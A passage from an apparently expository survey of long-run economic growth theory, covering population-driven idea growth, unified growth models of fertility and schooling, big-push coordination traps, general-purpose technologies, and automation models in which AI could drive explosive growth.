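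In the simulation, people in the twentieth century produce 110,000 times as many new ideas per year as people did between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. The table breaks this increase down into factors that multiply together.

| Period | Larger population | Help from earlier ideas | Larger reward to inventors | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 | 38 | 2.6 | 39 | 3,800 |
| 1900–2000 | 108 | 4.2 | 245 | 110,000 |

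Up to 1900, population and reward contribute about equally. Between these two periods, population's contribution almost triples, while the reward's rises more than sixfold. Jones uses "Industrial Revolution" to mean the rapid growth that led to twentieth-century living standards. In the model, it would have come more than 300 years later if the reward had stayed at its nineteenth-century level, but it would still have come. Even with a constant reward and no other shocks, the model produces thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by a sharp rise in income.

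Jones, however, infers the reward to inventors from the population data, as whatever value makes the model fit after counting people and past ideas. Printing, literacy and the scientific method would also raise the number of ideas per person, and the calculation would attribute their effects to better-paid inventors. The calculation therefore shows that population growth alone is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that property rights accounted for the rest. The simulation also has world population levelling off at over 25 billion around 2100, with growth peaking in 2025, more than half a century after the actual peak.

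Population and institutions complement each other in this model because their effects multiply. Among the 3.34 million people alive in 25,000 BC, a single new idea took several hundred years to appear, so even a large increase in the reward for invention would have produced few extra ideas per century. The same increase would produce far more in a world of billions.

### Why the loop broke

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but people can have only so many children. If land's share of output is a third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. World population growth never exceeded about 2.1 percent a year, so once technology improved by more than 0.7 percent a year, income per person had to rise. In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Oded Galor and David Weil describe this stage, in which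 population growth still absorbed much of the growth in output and incomes rose slowly.

Richer families then began to have fewer children, partly because time spent raising children meant giving up higher wages. Extra output raised living standards instead of supporting more people, so m fell from about 3 towards zero. Research kept expanding because population was still growing and a rising share of people worked in research, but that share cannot rise forever. If β is positive, technological progress therefore slows towards zero once population stops growing.

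Kremer's full model includes this reversal, so it does not predict an infinite population. But the dates fit only loosely. American income per person has grown fairly steadily at nearly 2 percent a year since about 1870, while world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. The end of the loop helps explain why growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, but something else, such as ideas getting harder to find, must have kept growth at the frontier steady before then.

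Such a loop can start again only if some input to research grows with output. The number of human researchers did so only while higher output led to more people. Machines that could do research would also grow in number with output, because investment rises with output. If production still depended on human labour, m would be 1 in Trammell and Korinek's version of that loop. Growth would then accelerate only if r were above 1, whereas in Kremer's farming economy r only had to exceed one third.

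## Education, fertility and the move from farming to industry

Kremer's full model assumes that population growth rises with income in poor societies but falls as income rises in rich ones. Unified growth models are meant to explain both this reversal and the Industrial Revolution. They have to produce stagnation, take-off and modern growth from one set of equations with fixed parameters.

The best known of these models is in Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). The paper divides European history into three stages. Between 500 and 1500, income per person did not grow. Between 1500 and 1820, total output grew by 0.3 and later 0.6 percent a year, but population growth absorbed two-thirds of the increase. Population growth then equaled 40 percent of output growth in 1820–1870 and 20 percent in 1929–1990. In England, births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell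 from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the 1900s. Demographers call the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives the demographic transition. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born at the start of the nineteenth century to 9.1 years for those born at its end.

### How parents choose

In Galor and Weil's model, parents divide their time between working and raising children. Each child takes a fixed share of that time, plus more for each year of schooling. Parents care about their own consumption and their children's total earnings, so they choose between having many children without schooling and fewer with it.

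The value of schooling depends on how fast technology is changing, an idea Galor and Weil take from the economist Theodore Schultz. Where farming methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods change, their parents' knowledge goes out of date, and people who can work out how to use a new method have an advantage. In the model, faster progress makes everyone's skills less useful, but it reduces the usefulness of educated people's skills by less.

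Parents choose the amount of schooling that produces the most skill for each hour they spend on their children. This amount depends on the rate of technological progress, not on the parents' income. Below a certain rate of progress, ĝ, they choose none.

Income affects the number of children instead. Suppose a child takes up 15 percent of a parent's time, plus 1 percent for each year of schooling. Everyone in the model has a single parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant. If poor parents have to work 85 percent of the time to survive, they can raise exactly one child each. If their income rises by about 6 percent, survival takes only 80 percent of their time, and they can raise 1.33 children. Parents in the model want to spend at most a fixed share of their time on children, here 20 percent, so further rises in income do not change family size. Five years of schooling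 per child would then bring the number back to 1, and eight years would reduce it to 0.87. Technological progress therefore raises population growth at first, by making parents richer, and lowers it later, by making schooling worthwhile.

### How slow change causes a jump

Two equations describe how schooling e and technological progress g develop from one generation to the next:

eₜ₊₁ = E(gₜ₊₁), which is zero whenever gₜ₊₁ is at or below ĝ

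gₜ₊₁ = G(eₜ, Lₜ)

The first is the parents' choice. In the second, progress is faster when the working generation is better educated or the population L is larger.

Both equations can be plotted as curves on a graph of progress against schooling, and the economy is in a steady state where they meet. When the population is small, they meet only at zero schooling and slow progress. As the population grows, the progress curve moves up, and eventually the curves also meet at a second stable point, with high schooling and fast progress. The economy stays at the low steady state, however, because parents still see no reason to educate their children. Once the population is so large that progress exceeds ĝ even without schooling, the low steady state vanishes and the economy moves to the high one.

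A made-up example shows how abrupt this can be. Let parents provide 2√(g − 10) years of schooling once progress exceeds 10 percent per generation, and let progress be a + 2e percent, where a is the progress that population alone would produce. If a is 9.9, nobody goes to school and progress stays at 9.9 percent. If population growth raises a to 10.1 and it stays there, the following happens:

| Generation | Years of schooling | Progress per generation |
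|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 11.4% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5.9 | 22.0% |
| 5 | 6.9 | 24.0% |
| Long run | 8.0 | 26.2% |

An increase of 0.2 points in *a* has raised long-run progress by more than 16 points. With generations of 25 years, that is a rise from about 0.4 to 0.9 percent a year. The change still takes more than a century, so it is sudden only compared with the millennia before it. Someone who had watched progress rise slowly from 9.7 to 9.9 percent per generation would have had no warning of it.

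The jump requires strong enough feedback, and Galor and Weil choose curves that allow it. In this example, one extra point of progress leads to about 4/e extra points in the next generation, so the acceleration builds until schooling reaches four years and then fades. If the feedback were below one-for-one from the start, schooling and progress would rise gradually once progress passed ĝ, without a jump.

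After the take-off, growth in their model is steady only if the population is constant. If population keeps growing, progress keeps speeding up, as in Kremer's simplest model. If ideas got harder to find, as in Jones's models, technology and population would both settle into constant growth rates.

Another flaw is that income per person in the model does not rise at all during the middle stage, when historical incomes were rising slowly. Galor and Weil attribute this to the simplifying assumption that schooling takes only parents' time and so never appears in measured output.

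Galor and Omer Moav published a variant in 2002 in which families differ in how much they value schooling. Those who value it more have an evolutionary advantage, so their share of the population gradually rises, and average schooling rises with it. Collins, in *Economic growth and evolution*, calls the model impressive but asks why anyone in it consumes more than subsistence, since people who spent everything above subsistence on raising children would come to dominate the population.

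### Farms that need land and factories that do not

Schooling plays no part in the other main explanation. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, which appeared in a journal in 2002, suppose that people always have two ways of producing the same good. Farms use land, labour and capital. Factories use only labour and capital:

factory output = A_I K^κ L^(1−κ)

A_I is the productivity of factories, K is capital, L is now the number of workers, and κ is capital's share of the costs. Nobody builds a factory until it can cover its costs. To see when that happens, let W be the wage and q the rent on a unit of capital. The cheapest way to make one unit of output spends a share κ of its cost on capital and the rest on labour. If the unit costs c, the firm therefore rents κc/q units of capital and hires (1 − κ)c/W workers. Putting these amounts into the equation and setting output to 1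 gives

c = (1/A_I) (q/κ)^κ (W/(1 − κ))^(1−κ)

The unit sells for 1, so a factory makes a profit only if c is below 1, which means

A_I > (q/κ)^κ (W/(1 − κ))^(1−κ)

As long as there are only farms, the right-hand side is constant. Hansen and Prescott's figures imply that farm productivity grows by about 0.09 percent a year. With land's share at 0.3, population then grows by 0.3 percent a year, which cancels the gain and keeps W and q constant. Meanwhile, A_I grows by about 1.2 percent a year, so it must eventually pass the threshold. A factory technology with a hundredth of the necessary productivity would become profitable after about 390 years and would have no effect on output until then.

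In the calibrated model, less than 1 percent of capital and labour remains on farms three generations (about a century) after the first factories open. Growth in output per worker rises from zero towards 2 percent a year. Land loses value relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9 percent in 1990.

Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, ran the model on Gregory Clark's English data for 1245 to 1845. Because they set factory productivity to first pass the threshold in 1745, the exercise cannot explain why industry began then. In that first period, factories use 31 percent of capital and 12 percent of labour. Factories use more than 95 percent of capital by 1870 and more than 95 percent of labour by 1895.

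The exercise is more informative about farming. Clark's series shows farm productivity falling sharply after the mid-fifteenth century. When Hansen and colleagues removed this fall, factories still became profitable in 1745. Higher farm productivity did not keep farms competitive for longer because it led to a larger population, which brought wages back down. This result is reassuring because Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the fall to an error in Clark's data.

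### What each model explains and assumes

| | Galor and Weil | Hansen and Prescott |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress | Comes from population and schooling | Assumed, at a constant rate for each technology |
| Fall in births | Comes from the return to schooling | Assumed, using data on income and population growth |
| Land | Always necessary | Loses importance as factories spread |
| Capital | Left out | Included |
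| Reason for the jump | The steady state without schooling vanishes | Factories become profitable |

Hansen and Prescott's model shows how rapid progress in one technology can stay hidden until it suddenly matters, but it assumes that progress without explaining it. Factory productivity in the model grows 13 times as fast as farm productivity for centuries before anyone builds a factory, and Hansen and Prescott do not say who was improving it. They also acknowledge that their theory is "silent" on why population growth eventually falls. They assume that it rises until living standards have doubled, then declines to zero by the time living standards are 18 times their original level.

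On the other hand, they explain why production came to depend less on land, which Galor and Weil do not. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this change accounts for much of England's apparent jump in productivity growth after 1810. In Galor and Weil's model, production always needs land, and incomes rise only because technology outpaces population. Galor and Weil do suggest that imported grain and emigration to the New World may have eased Europe's shortage of land at a crucial time, after incomes had begun to rise but before families became smaller.

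### Evidence from Prussia and elsewhere

Economists have tested the choice between more children and more schooling more closely than any other part of the theory. Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann (2010), in *The Trade-off between Fertility and Education*, compared 334 Prussian counties in 1849, more than thirty years before Prussian birth rates began to fall. Prussia had made schooling nearly compulsory in 1763 but did not enforce the rule strictly, so primary enrolment ranged from 33 to 99 percent. After adjusting for differences such as urbanisation, religion and life expectancy, they found that counties with 10 percentage points more enrolment had about 1.8 fewer young children per 100 women of childbearing age, compared with an average of 64 per 100.

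This comparison does not show which caused which, so Becker and colleagues looked for differences in schooling that had nothing to do with family size. They used two sources of such differences. The first was the presence of large landowners, who gained little from an educated workforce and had reason to oppose paying for schools. The second was distance to Wittenberg, where Martin Luther had preached that every Christian should be able to read the Bible. Using only these differences, they found that a 10-point increase in enrolment led to about 5 fewer children per 100 women. They also found an effect in the other direction. Where men were scarce, women had fewer children, and more of those children went to school.

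The result depends on the assumption that landownership and distance to Wittenberg affected births only through schooling. No test can confirm this, although the estimates based on each were similar. Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann (2012) found that schooling also reduced births in Prussia in 1816.

The changes over time fit less well. Enrolment in Prussia rose from 58 percent in 1816 to 80 percent in 1849. If 10 points more enrolment means 5 fewer children per 100 women, the number of children per 100 women should have fallen by 11. It fell by 3, from 67 to 64, and Becker and colleagues attribute most of that fall to food shortages in the 1840s. This is consistent with Galor and Weil's model if rising incomes offset the effect of schooling, but then the trade-off between children and schooling does not by itself explain when births started to fall. However, Becker and colleagues find that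 births fell more between 1880 and 1905 in counties that had more schooling in 1849.

Two studies examine whether faster technological change causes parents to want more schooling for their children. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, cited in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, found that new crop technology during India's Green Revolution raised the return to schooling and that enrolment rose in response. *Testing unified growth theory* (2023) covers 21 industrialised countries from 1750 to 2000 and measures progress by patents per person, research spending, and investment in equipment and intellectual property. Faster progress went with more education and lower fertility, even after adjusting for income, mortality and the gender wage gap. To separate cause from effect, the study also used foreign patents, with weights based on each foreign country's genetic distance from the country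 being studied. The finding held, though foreign patents may also reflect trade or shared ideas about family life, which could affect births directly.

Evidence from the twentieth century mostly supports the trade-off between the number of children and their education. Becker and colleagues describe a campaign against hookworm in the American South that made schooling more worthwhile by improving children's health. School attendance rose and births fell. In China, by contrast, relaxing the one-child policy increased the enrolment of first-born children.

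### Industry came before mass schooling

Britain is the most awkward case for the theory, since it industrialised first but was slow to educate its children. According to figures from Galor and Moav that Becker and colleagues report, only 11 percent of English children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school in 1855, and 25 percent in 1870. These figures may be too low, because people born in the early 1850s averaged 5.2 years of schooling, which would require about half of that age group to be in school at any one time. Even so, Prussia in mid-century had far more schooling than Britain and much less industry. Much early factory work also required little education, and Galor and Weil accept that parts of the Industrial Revolution reduced the need for skill in the long run.

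They reply that demand for skill in their model depends on how fast technology changes. New methods require skill while people are still learning to use them, even if the work later becomes simple. Other defenders change the order of events. In the model in *The empirics of economic growth over time and across nations* (Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde, 2022), better technology first leads people to build up machinery and other physical capital. Incomes grow moderately while schooling stays low and families stay large. Skilled workers are more productive with more capital, so demand for schooling eventually rises and births fall. When Cervellati and colleagues calibrate the model to England, income growth accelerates at this second stage and temporarily exceeds its long-run rate, because people are accumulating both skills and capital. Part of the recent slowdown in rich countries could then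 be the end of that temporary boost.

This version fits British history better, but gives schooling a smaller role. Schooling can help explain why growth sped up after the mid-nineteenth century and lasted, but the first decades of industrialisation must have had another cause.

The late fall in births raises a similar problem. English fertility peaked in 1871, about a century after industrialisation began. Galor and Weil's model predicts a delay, since higher incomes initially allow larger families, but not its length. Other explanations also fit the timing. Women's wages may have risen relative to men's, so that time away from work meant more lost income, or parents may have come to rely less on their children for support. A unified model does not need to include schooling. *Birth, Death, and Development* (Strulik and Weisdorf, 2008) explains the shift from stagnation to growth through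 the interplay of technology, child mortality and births.

### Mokyr and useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr argues that the missing cause is cultural. In his account, craft skill and scientific understanding began to correct each other. This needed only a small number of capable engineers, instrument makers and natural philosophers who believed that knowledge of nature should serve practical ends and who shared what they found. Europe's scholars wrote to one another across borders, and a thinker whose ideas offended one ruler could often move to another's territory. Because the account depends on so few people, it would help explain why Britain could industrialise while most of its children had little schooling, which averages for the whole population cannot explain.

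In Galor and Weil's equations, such a culture would let a society progress faster with the same population and schooling. It would move the progress curve up, as a larger population does, so the low steady state would vanish at a smaller population. Galor and Weil say that cultural differences could affect when a country escapes stagnation, so the two explanations are compatible, and the disagreement is over which moved the curve more. Culture is difficult to measure, however, and the first Industrial Revolution happened only once, so it is hard to show that any particular feature of European thought that preceded it was decisive.

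Galor (2026) argues that for much of history, growth depended less on creating new technologies than on the conditions for skill formation, smaller families and social adaptation. His argument concerns when and how fast whole societies became richer, whereas Mokyr mainly asks why invention did not run out, as it had after earlier bursts of ingenuity. The Prussian evidence shows how families weighed schooling against having more children. It does not show why technology had begun to change so quickly, so it cannot decide between the two accounts.

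## Thresholds, coordination and general-purpose technologies

In the models of the previous section, an economy industrialises once its population or technology has grown far enough. But a country might have everything it needs and still stay poor because no firm wants to industrialise alone. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan made this argument in 1943 and called for a "big push", in which many industries invest at once and sell to one another's workers. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) shows when the argument holds.

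### Factories that pay only together

In their model, people spend the same amount on every good. Cottage workers make one unit each. A factory needs some workers just to operate, but each additional worker makes more than one unit. The factory cannot charge more than the cottages do without losing its customers.

Suppose there are 100 workers for each good, a factory needs 20 workers as overhead, and each further worker makes 2 units. A cottage worker earns 1, but factories have to pay 1.5 because factory work is unpleasant.

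| | One factory, cottages elsewhere | Factories in every industry |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, at a price of 1 | 100 | 160 |
| Workers, including overhead | 70 | 100 |
| Wage bill | 105 | 150 |
| Profit | −5 | 10 |

If every other industry uses cottages, a factory loses money, so nobody builds one. If every industry has a factory, all of them are profitable and nobody wants to close. The same people with the same technology can therefore have an income of 100 or 160 per industry. If a share s of industries have factories, income is

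y = (100 − 20s) / (1 − s/2)

The numerator is the number of workers left after overhead, and the denominator is the average labour needed per unit. A factory breaks even when income is 120, which happens when half of the industries have factories. Factories lose money below that share and make a profit above it.

The higher factory wage is essential. Without it, a firm would add to other firms' sales only through its profits, so a loss-making factory would shrink everyone's market. At the cottage wage, a factory with an overhead of 60 workers would lose 10 on its own, and each factory would lose 20 if every industry had one. In the example above, the lone factory loses 5 but pays its workers 35 more than they would earn in cottages, so total spending rises by 30. Murphy and colleagues describe two other ways an unprofitable investment can help other firms. It may cost money now but create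 customers later, or it may help pay for a railway that many firms need.

A big push has a level effect, meaning that it raises output but not the long-run growth rate. If the economy in the example took twenty years to industrialise, it would grow by 2.4 percent a year over that period and then stop growing. A big push also needs no new technology, so the theory can explain how poor countries catch up but does not explain well why Britain industrialised first.

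Income stays at 100 until factories appear, so the growth rate would not show that such an economy was near its threshold. The size of the market is a better guide. In *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) argue that farming or exports must first create demand for manufactures, and that income must be shared widely enough to be spent on mass-produced goods instead of luxuries. If such demand raised income to 120 in the example, a factory could break even on its own and the trap would disappear.

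### Evidence against the big push

The obvious objection is that a factory that can export does not need rich customers at home. Murphy and colleagues reply with evidence that, from the early 1950s to the early 1970s, domestic demand accounted for 72 to 74 percent of industrial growth in fast-growing countries with more than 20 million people, and for 53 percent even in South Korea. But these figures do not show whether firms could have sold more abroad, and nearly half of South Korea's industrial growth came from other sources, chiefly exports. The railway version of the argument is more convincing, since a country cannot import a rail network.

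The trap may also disappear if firms decide one after another. In the example, once more than half of the industries have factories, the rest will follow. The firm whose factory would pass that threshold therefore has a reason to build, and so do earlier firms if they can count on later ones to build. Murphy and colleagues respond only that they believe their version captures the essentials. *Start-Up Costs and Pecuniary Externalities as Barriers to Economic Development* gives a better answer, a model in which firms enter over time and the economy can still get stuck. Producers with few specialised inputs rely on labour-intensive methods, which gives other firms little reason to develop new inputs.

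The record of growth accelerations fits the theory less well. A deep trap should make take-offs rare but lasting, whereas Hausmann and colleagues found that they were common and often short-lived. Defenders of the theory can answer that the short-lived take-offs were pushes that stopped too soon. If 40 percent of industries in the example built factories, each factory would lose about 1 and would close when its subsidies ended. But then the theory fits success and failure equally well, so an episode can test it only if someone measures the threshold beforehand.

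Stiglitz (1992) points out that theories of this kind were part of the intellectual background to industrial policy in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their influence on policy does not show that coordination caused these economies' growth, and governments can also coordinate investment badly.

### Thresholds in skill

Skills can create a similar trap. *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development* (Azariadis and Drazen, 1990) shows that countries with similar technology can end up on different growth paths, contrary to what standard models often imply, if the return to acquiring skill rises with the skill a society already has. Suppose training costs 7 percent of a person's lifetime earnings. It raises those earnings by 4 percent where average skill is low, and by 12 percent where average skill is above some threshold. Nobody in the low-skill country trains, so average skill never reaches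 the threshold.

Crossing the threshold would let the poorer country catch up with the richer one. It would permanently raise growth at the frontier only if training remained worthwhile no matter how skilled people already were. The return to training might give some warning of the crossing, especially in the most skilled cities, which would probably cross first.

*AI Investment and Economic Growth* (Suzusho, 2026) applies the idea to artificial intelligence. In its model, firms must spend a minimum amount before AI helps them at all, and workers decide how much to train before they know whether firms will invest. Workers' expectations about investment can therefore be self-fulfilling. Suppose AI costs a firm half of its current output and raises its later output by 24 percent. With one set of values for the model's other parameters, workers who expect no investment spend 25 percent of their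 early working life training. The firm would then give up 0.375 units of output now to gain 0.36 later, so it does not invest. Workers who expect investment train for 38 percent of that time, which leaves the firm less output to give up now and makes workers more productive later. The firm then gives up 0.31 units to gain 0.39, so it invests.

In the high-investment case, the next generation inherits the better technology and improves it by the same percentage, so growth is permanently higher. This result assumes, as Romer's model does, that ideas don't get harder to find. Suzusho's proof that both outcomes can exist is also incomplete because it covers whether each extra unit of investment is profitable, but not whether the firm recovers the minimum outlay.

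### Take-off when markets are large enough

The word "take-off" comes from the economic historian W. W. Rostow, whose *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) applied it to two or three decades in which investment rises from about 5 to over 10 percent of national income and growth becomes self-sustaining. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802. In Solow's model, higher investment raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, so the leading industries and supportive institutions that Rostow also required would have to explain most of the sustained growth. Rostow's timing is also doubtful. Simon Kuznets objected that investment had usually risen more gradually, and Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity had been growing since about 1600.

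Peretto (2015), in *From Smith to Schumpeter*, derives a take-off from firms' decisions about research. Developing a better product costs the same whether a firm sells a thousand units or a million, so research pays only when sales per firm are large enough. An existing firm's return to research is

a (x − c)

where x is its sales revenue minus production costs, c is its fixed operating cost (both relative to the quality of its product), and a reflects how much of the benefit from better quality the firm keeps. At first the number of firms is fixed, so x rises as population grows. Firms start research once the return matches what investors could earn elsewhere. If the market grows at rate g, the time until take-off is

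T = ln(x_T / x₀) / g

where x₀ is the starting value of x and x_T is the threshold. In an example from Peretto's 2012 slides for *From Smith to Schumpeter*, x starts at half the threshold and population grows by 0.1 percent a year. Because land is fixed, the market grows by only 0.08 percent, and the take-off is 875 years away.

After take-off, new firms enter and divide the market, which stops sales per firm from rising indefinitely. Growth accelerates, then settles at a constant rate that does not depend on population size. Peretto's take-off is therefore a lasting rise in frontier growth, from zero to a positive rate, but later increases in market size have only level effects. The process can also stall if new firms enter before existing ones start research, because their entry may keep every firm too small for research to be profitable.

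Past growth would be a poor guide to the date of take-off. A larger population can bring some economies of scale beforehand, but these gains fade. Sales per firm relative to the cost of research would be more informative, and so would a rise in the number of new firms.

Peretto's model also offers an explanation for why China and India did not industrialise first, a question Kremer's model left open. *Agricultural Revolution and Industrialization* (Chu, Peretto and Wang, 2020) argues that most people in both countries worked on farms and so did not enlarge the market for industrial firms. In the United States, the share of workers on farms fell from about 80 to 60 percent in the early nineteenth century, which doubled the share in other work. Population growth alone, at 1.8 percent a year, would have taken 39 years to enlarge the market as much, so the paper concludes that the shift brought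 the American take-off forward by about four decades.

Their simulated growth rates are close to the American record:

| Century | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth | 1.08% | 1.20% |
| Twentieth | 2.24% | 2.12% |
| Twenty-first | 1.04% | 1.13% |

The model's calibration makes this weaker support than it looks. It sets long-run growth to 1 percent, uses a markup on firms' costs chosen to match average historical growth, and uses a starting point that puts the take-off before the mid-nineteenth century. Other versions of the model bring the take-off forward through foreign demand (Chu, Peretto and Xu's *Export-Led Takeoff in a Schumpeterian Economy*, 2023) or public spending (Chu, Peretto and Wang's *Paving the Road to Prosperity*, 2025). With several possible triggers, we cannot tell from the date of a single take-off which one mattered.

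Trammell points out in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that almost all models of this type imply that an economy could grow at an ever-increasing rate by concentrating its researchers on fewer and fewer products. If that were true, economies would have wasted an enormous opportunity for centuries. Trammell finds it much more plausible that research on a single product runs into severely diminishing returns, which most of these models leave out.

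### Technologies that need other inventions

A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, is one that many industries can use and that leads to further inventions in each. This creates another coordination problem. Few firms will design electrical machinery before a good power supply exists, and better power is worth less without machinery to use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, conclude that if the technology's suppliers and users deal only through ordinary market transactions, both innovate "too little, too late".

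Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, model how output changes between a new technology's arrival and its adoption. The technology is useless until people have developed enough components for it, so some workers leave production to do research while everyone else keeps using the old technology. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and 10 of them spend ten years developing components. Output drops to 90 for a decade. If the new technology makes each worker 30 percent more productive, output jumps to 130 when firms switch and the researchers return to production.

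Each new technology has a level effect in this example. A series of them can sustain growth, but a lasting rise in the frontier growth rate requires them to arrive more often, bring larger gains or make research more productive. Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, assumes that a new technology improves research, and growth in that model ends up permanently higher. American incomes grew steadily through steam, electricity and computing, so these technologies seem to have kept growth going without making it much faster.

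Petsas also objects that in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, the cycles become shorter as population grows and eventually disappear. Petsas avoids this by assuming that innovation is harder in a larger economy. In Petsas's model, the new technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, taking slightly longer to go from 1 to 10 percent of industries than from 10 to 50 percent. National output may therefore benefit little for a long time after the first industries adopt the technology.

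Falling share prices could be an early sign that a new technology is about to raise growth, because the technology reduces the value of firms that depend on the old one. Petsas cites work by Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic on the crash of 1973–74, which found that the largest losses were in industries that relied heavily on information technology. If the oil shock had been the main cause, the largest losses would be expected in the industries that used the most energy. But share prices fall for many reasons, so a crash alone is weak evidence that growth is about to rise.

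Electrification is the standard historical case. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. By 1920, about half of American households and most businesses had electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, find that electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries than information technology later did, although the price of information technology was falling steeply.

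### Computing and the productivity J-curve

Part of the initial dip may come from the way statisticians measure output. When a firm pays staff to redesign its work around new software, statisticians count the labour as an input but often miss the asset it creates. If 10 of a firm's 100 workers do this for a year, measured productivity falls by 10 percent even though all 100 are producing something useful. When the new system later raises output, statisticians attribute the gain to productivity growth because they never counted the investment. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true path and then catches up, tracing a J. Much of the dip in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model would likewise disappear if statisticians counted new components as output.

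Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimate how much of this investment official American figures omit. They correct total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) for the uncounted investment that accompanies research, software and computer hardware. Corrected productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware. The effect of AI was still small in 2018, but growing.

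These estimates imply that official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017, which is too little to explain the slowdown. Syverson (2022), in slides for *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that productivity growth slowed in 27 of 32 OECD countries after 2004. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent a year. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if official figures understated annual growth by more after it began than before. At 0.3 points a year, the American gap in 2004 would have taken about 34 years to build up. Unless the gap began before about 1970, official figures understated annual growth by at least as much before the slowdown as after it.

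The correction shows that computing raised the level of productivity by more than official figures suggest, but it provides no evidence of a lasting rise in frontier growth. The early part of a J-curve also cannot show that a boom is coming. The model predicts heavy spending on software and reorganisation with little measured gain before productivity rises, but a failed investment would look the same.

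## Machines that replace labour in production

Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took over some production work and left the rest to people. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1998) models such inventions, which reduce the labour a task needs but increase the capital it needs. For a given rate of technological improvement, the economy's growth depends on how many tasks machines can do, and the pattern of growth changes once they can do all of them.

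### Tasks and capital's exponent

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present the model in its simplest form. Output is the product of many tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, and the powers add up to 1. A unit of labour can do a unit of any task. Once someone has invented a machine for a task, a unit of capital can do it instead. With four equally important tasks, one of them automated, output depends on K^(1/4) L^(3/4). When a machine takes over a second task, this becomes K^(1/2) L^(1/2). In general, if a share f of tasks is automated,

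output = A K^f L^(1−f)

leaving out a constant. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output does. With technology growing at rate g and a fixed number of workers, output growth equals g plus f times output growth, so

output growth = g / (1 − f)

Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes machines, and those machines raise output again. This loop is stronger when machines do more of the tasks. When g is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent if machines do a third of tasks, 3 percent if they do two thirds and 10 percent if they do nine tenths.

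The exponent f is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The model therefore implies that both growth and capital's share should have risen as machines spread. As Aghion and colleagues point out, both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain this by arguing that people invent new tasks for labour as fast as machines take over old ones. Another possibility is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so the tasks left to people hold back output. Either way, two centuries of automation offer little direct support for the formula.

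The machines also have to be worth buying. Zeira, in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, describes a feedback loop in which high wages encourage firms to mechanise and mechanisation raises wages. Growth takes off only if the economy is productive enough to begin with, and monopolies can prevent this takeoff by keeping wages low.

### Machines that build machines

As f approaches 1, labour drops out of the equation. Trammell and Korinek begin with the case in which a machine can do anything a person can:

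output = A K + B L

B is what a worker produces in a year. A is what a machine produces, measured in new machines. The number of machines can grow and the number of workers is fixed, so output is soon almost proportional to capital. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of machines wears out each year, growth approaches

s A − d

Suppose that every year each machine produces output worth half its cost, people invest 40 percent of all output, and 10 percent of machines wear out. The economy then grows by 10 percent a year indefinitely with no improvement in technology, which is impossible in Solow's model.

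If A also improves by 2 percent a year, it doubles every 35 years. Output then grows double-exponentially, with the annual growth rate rising from 10 percent to 30 percent after 35 years and 70 percent after 70 years. Firms would also have more reason to improve machines, since a shortage of workers would no longer limit what the machines could produce.

This can happen even if machines replace people in only some industries. Suppose machines can build other machines unaided, but consumer goods still need people, and capital's exponent in the production of those goods is one third. If the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year, consumption grows by 3.3 percent and labour's share of income from consumer goods stays at two thirds. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case because it requires σ in the consumer industries to be exactly 1.

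How fast machines can multiply depends on what they cost. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate when copying AI workers would be enough to produce growth of 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, without any technological progress. An AI system that does the work of one person must cost no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a system able to replace a worker would cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity, assuming it needs as much computing as a human brain, at 10^15 operations a second. People would then have to save 20 percent of output, which is an ordinary rate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save all output. Falling hardware prices would close that gap in about eight years if they halve every two and a half years, the rate Erdil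 and Besiroglu cite. However, the estimate leaves out robot bodies, and a single industrial robot costs around $100,000, so it is much more convincing for office work than for building or nursing.

### When costly robots become worth building

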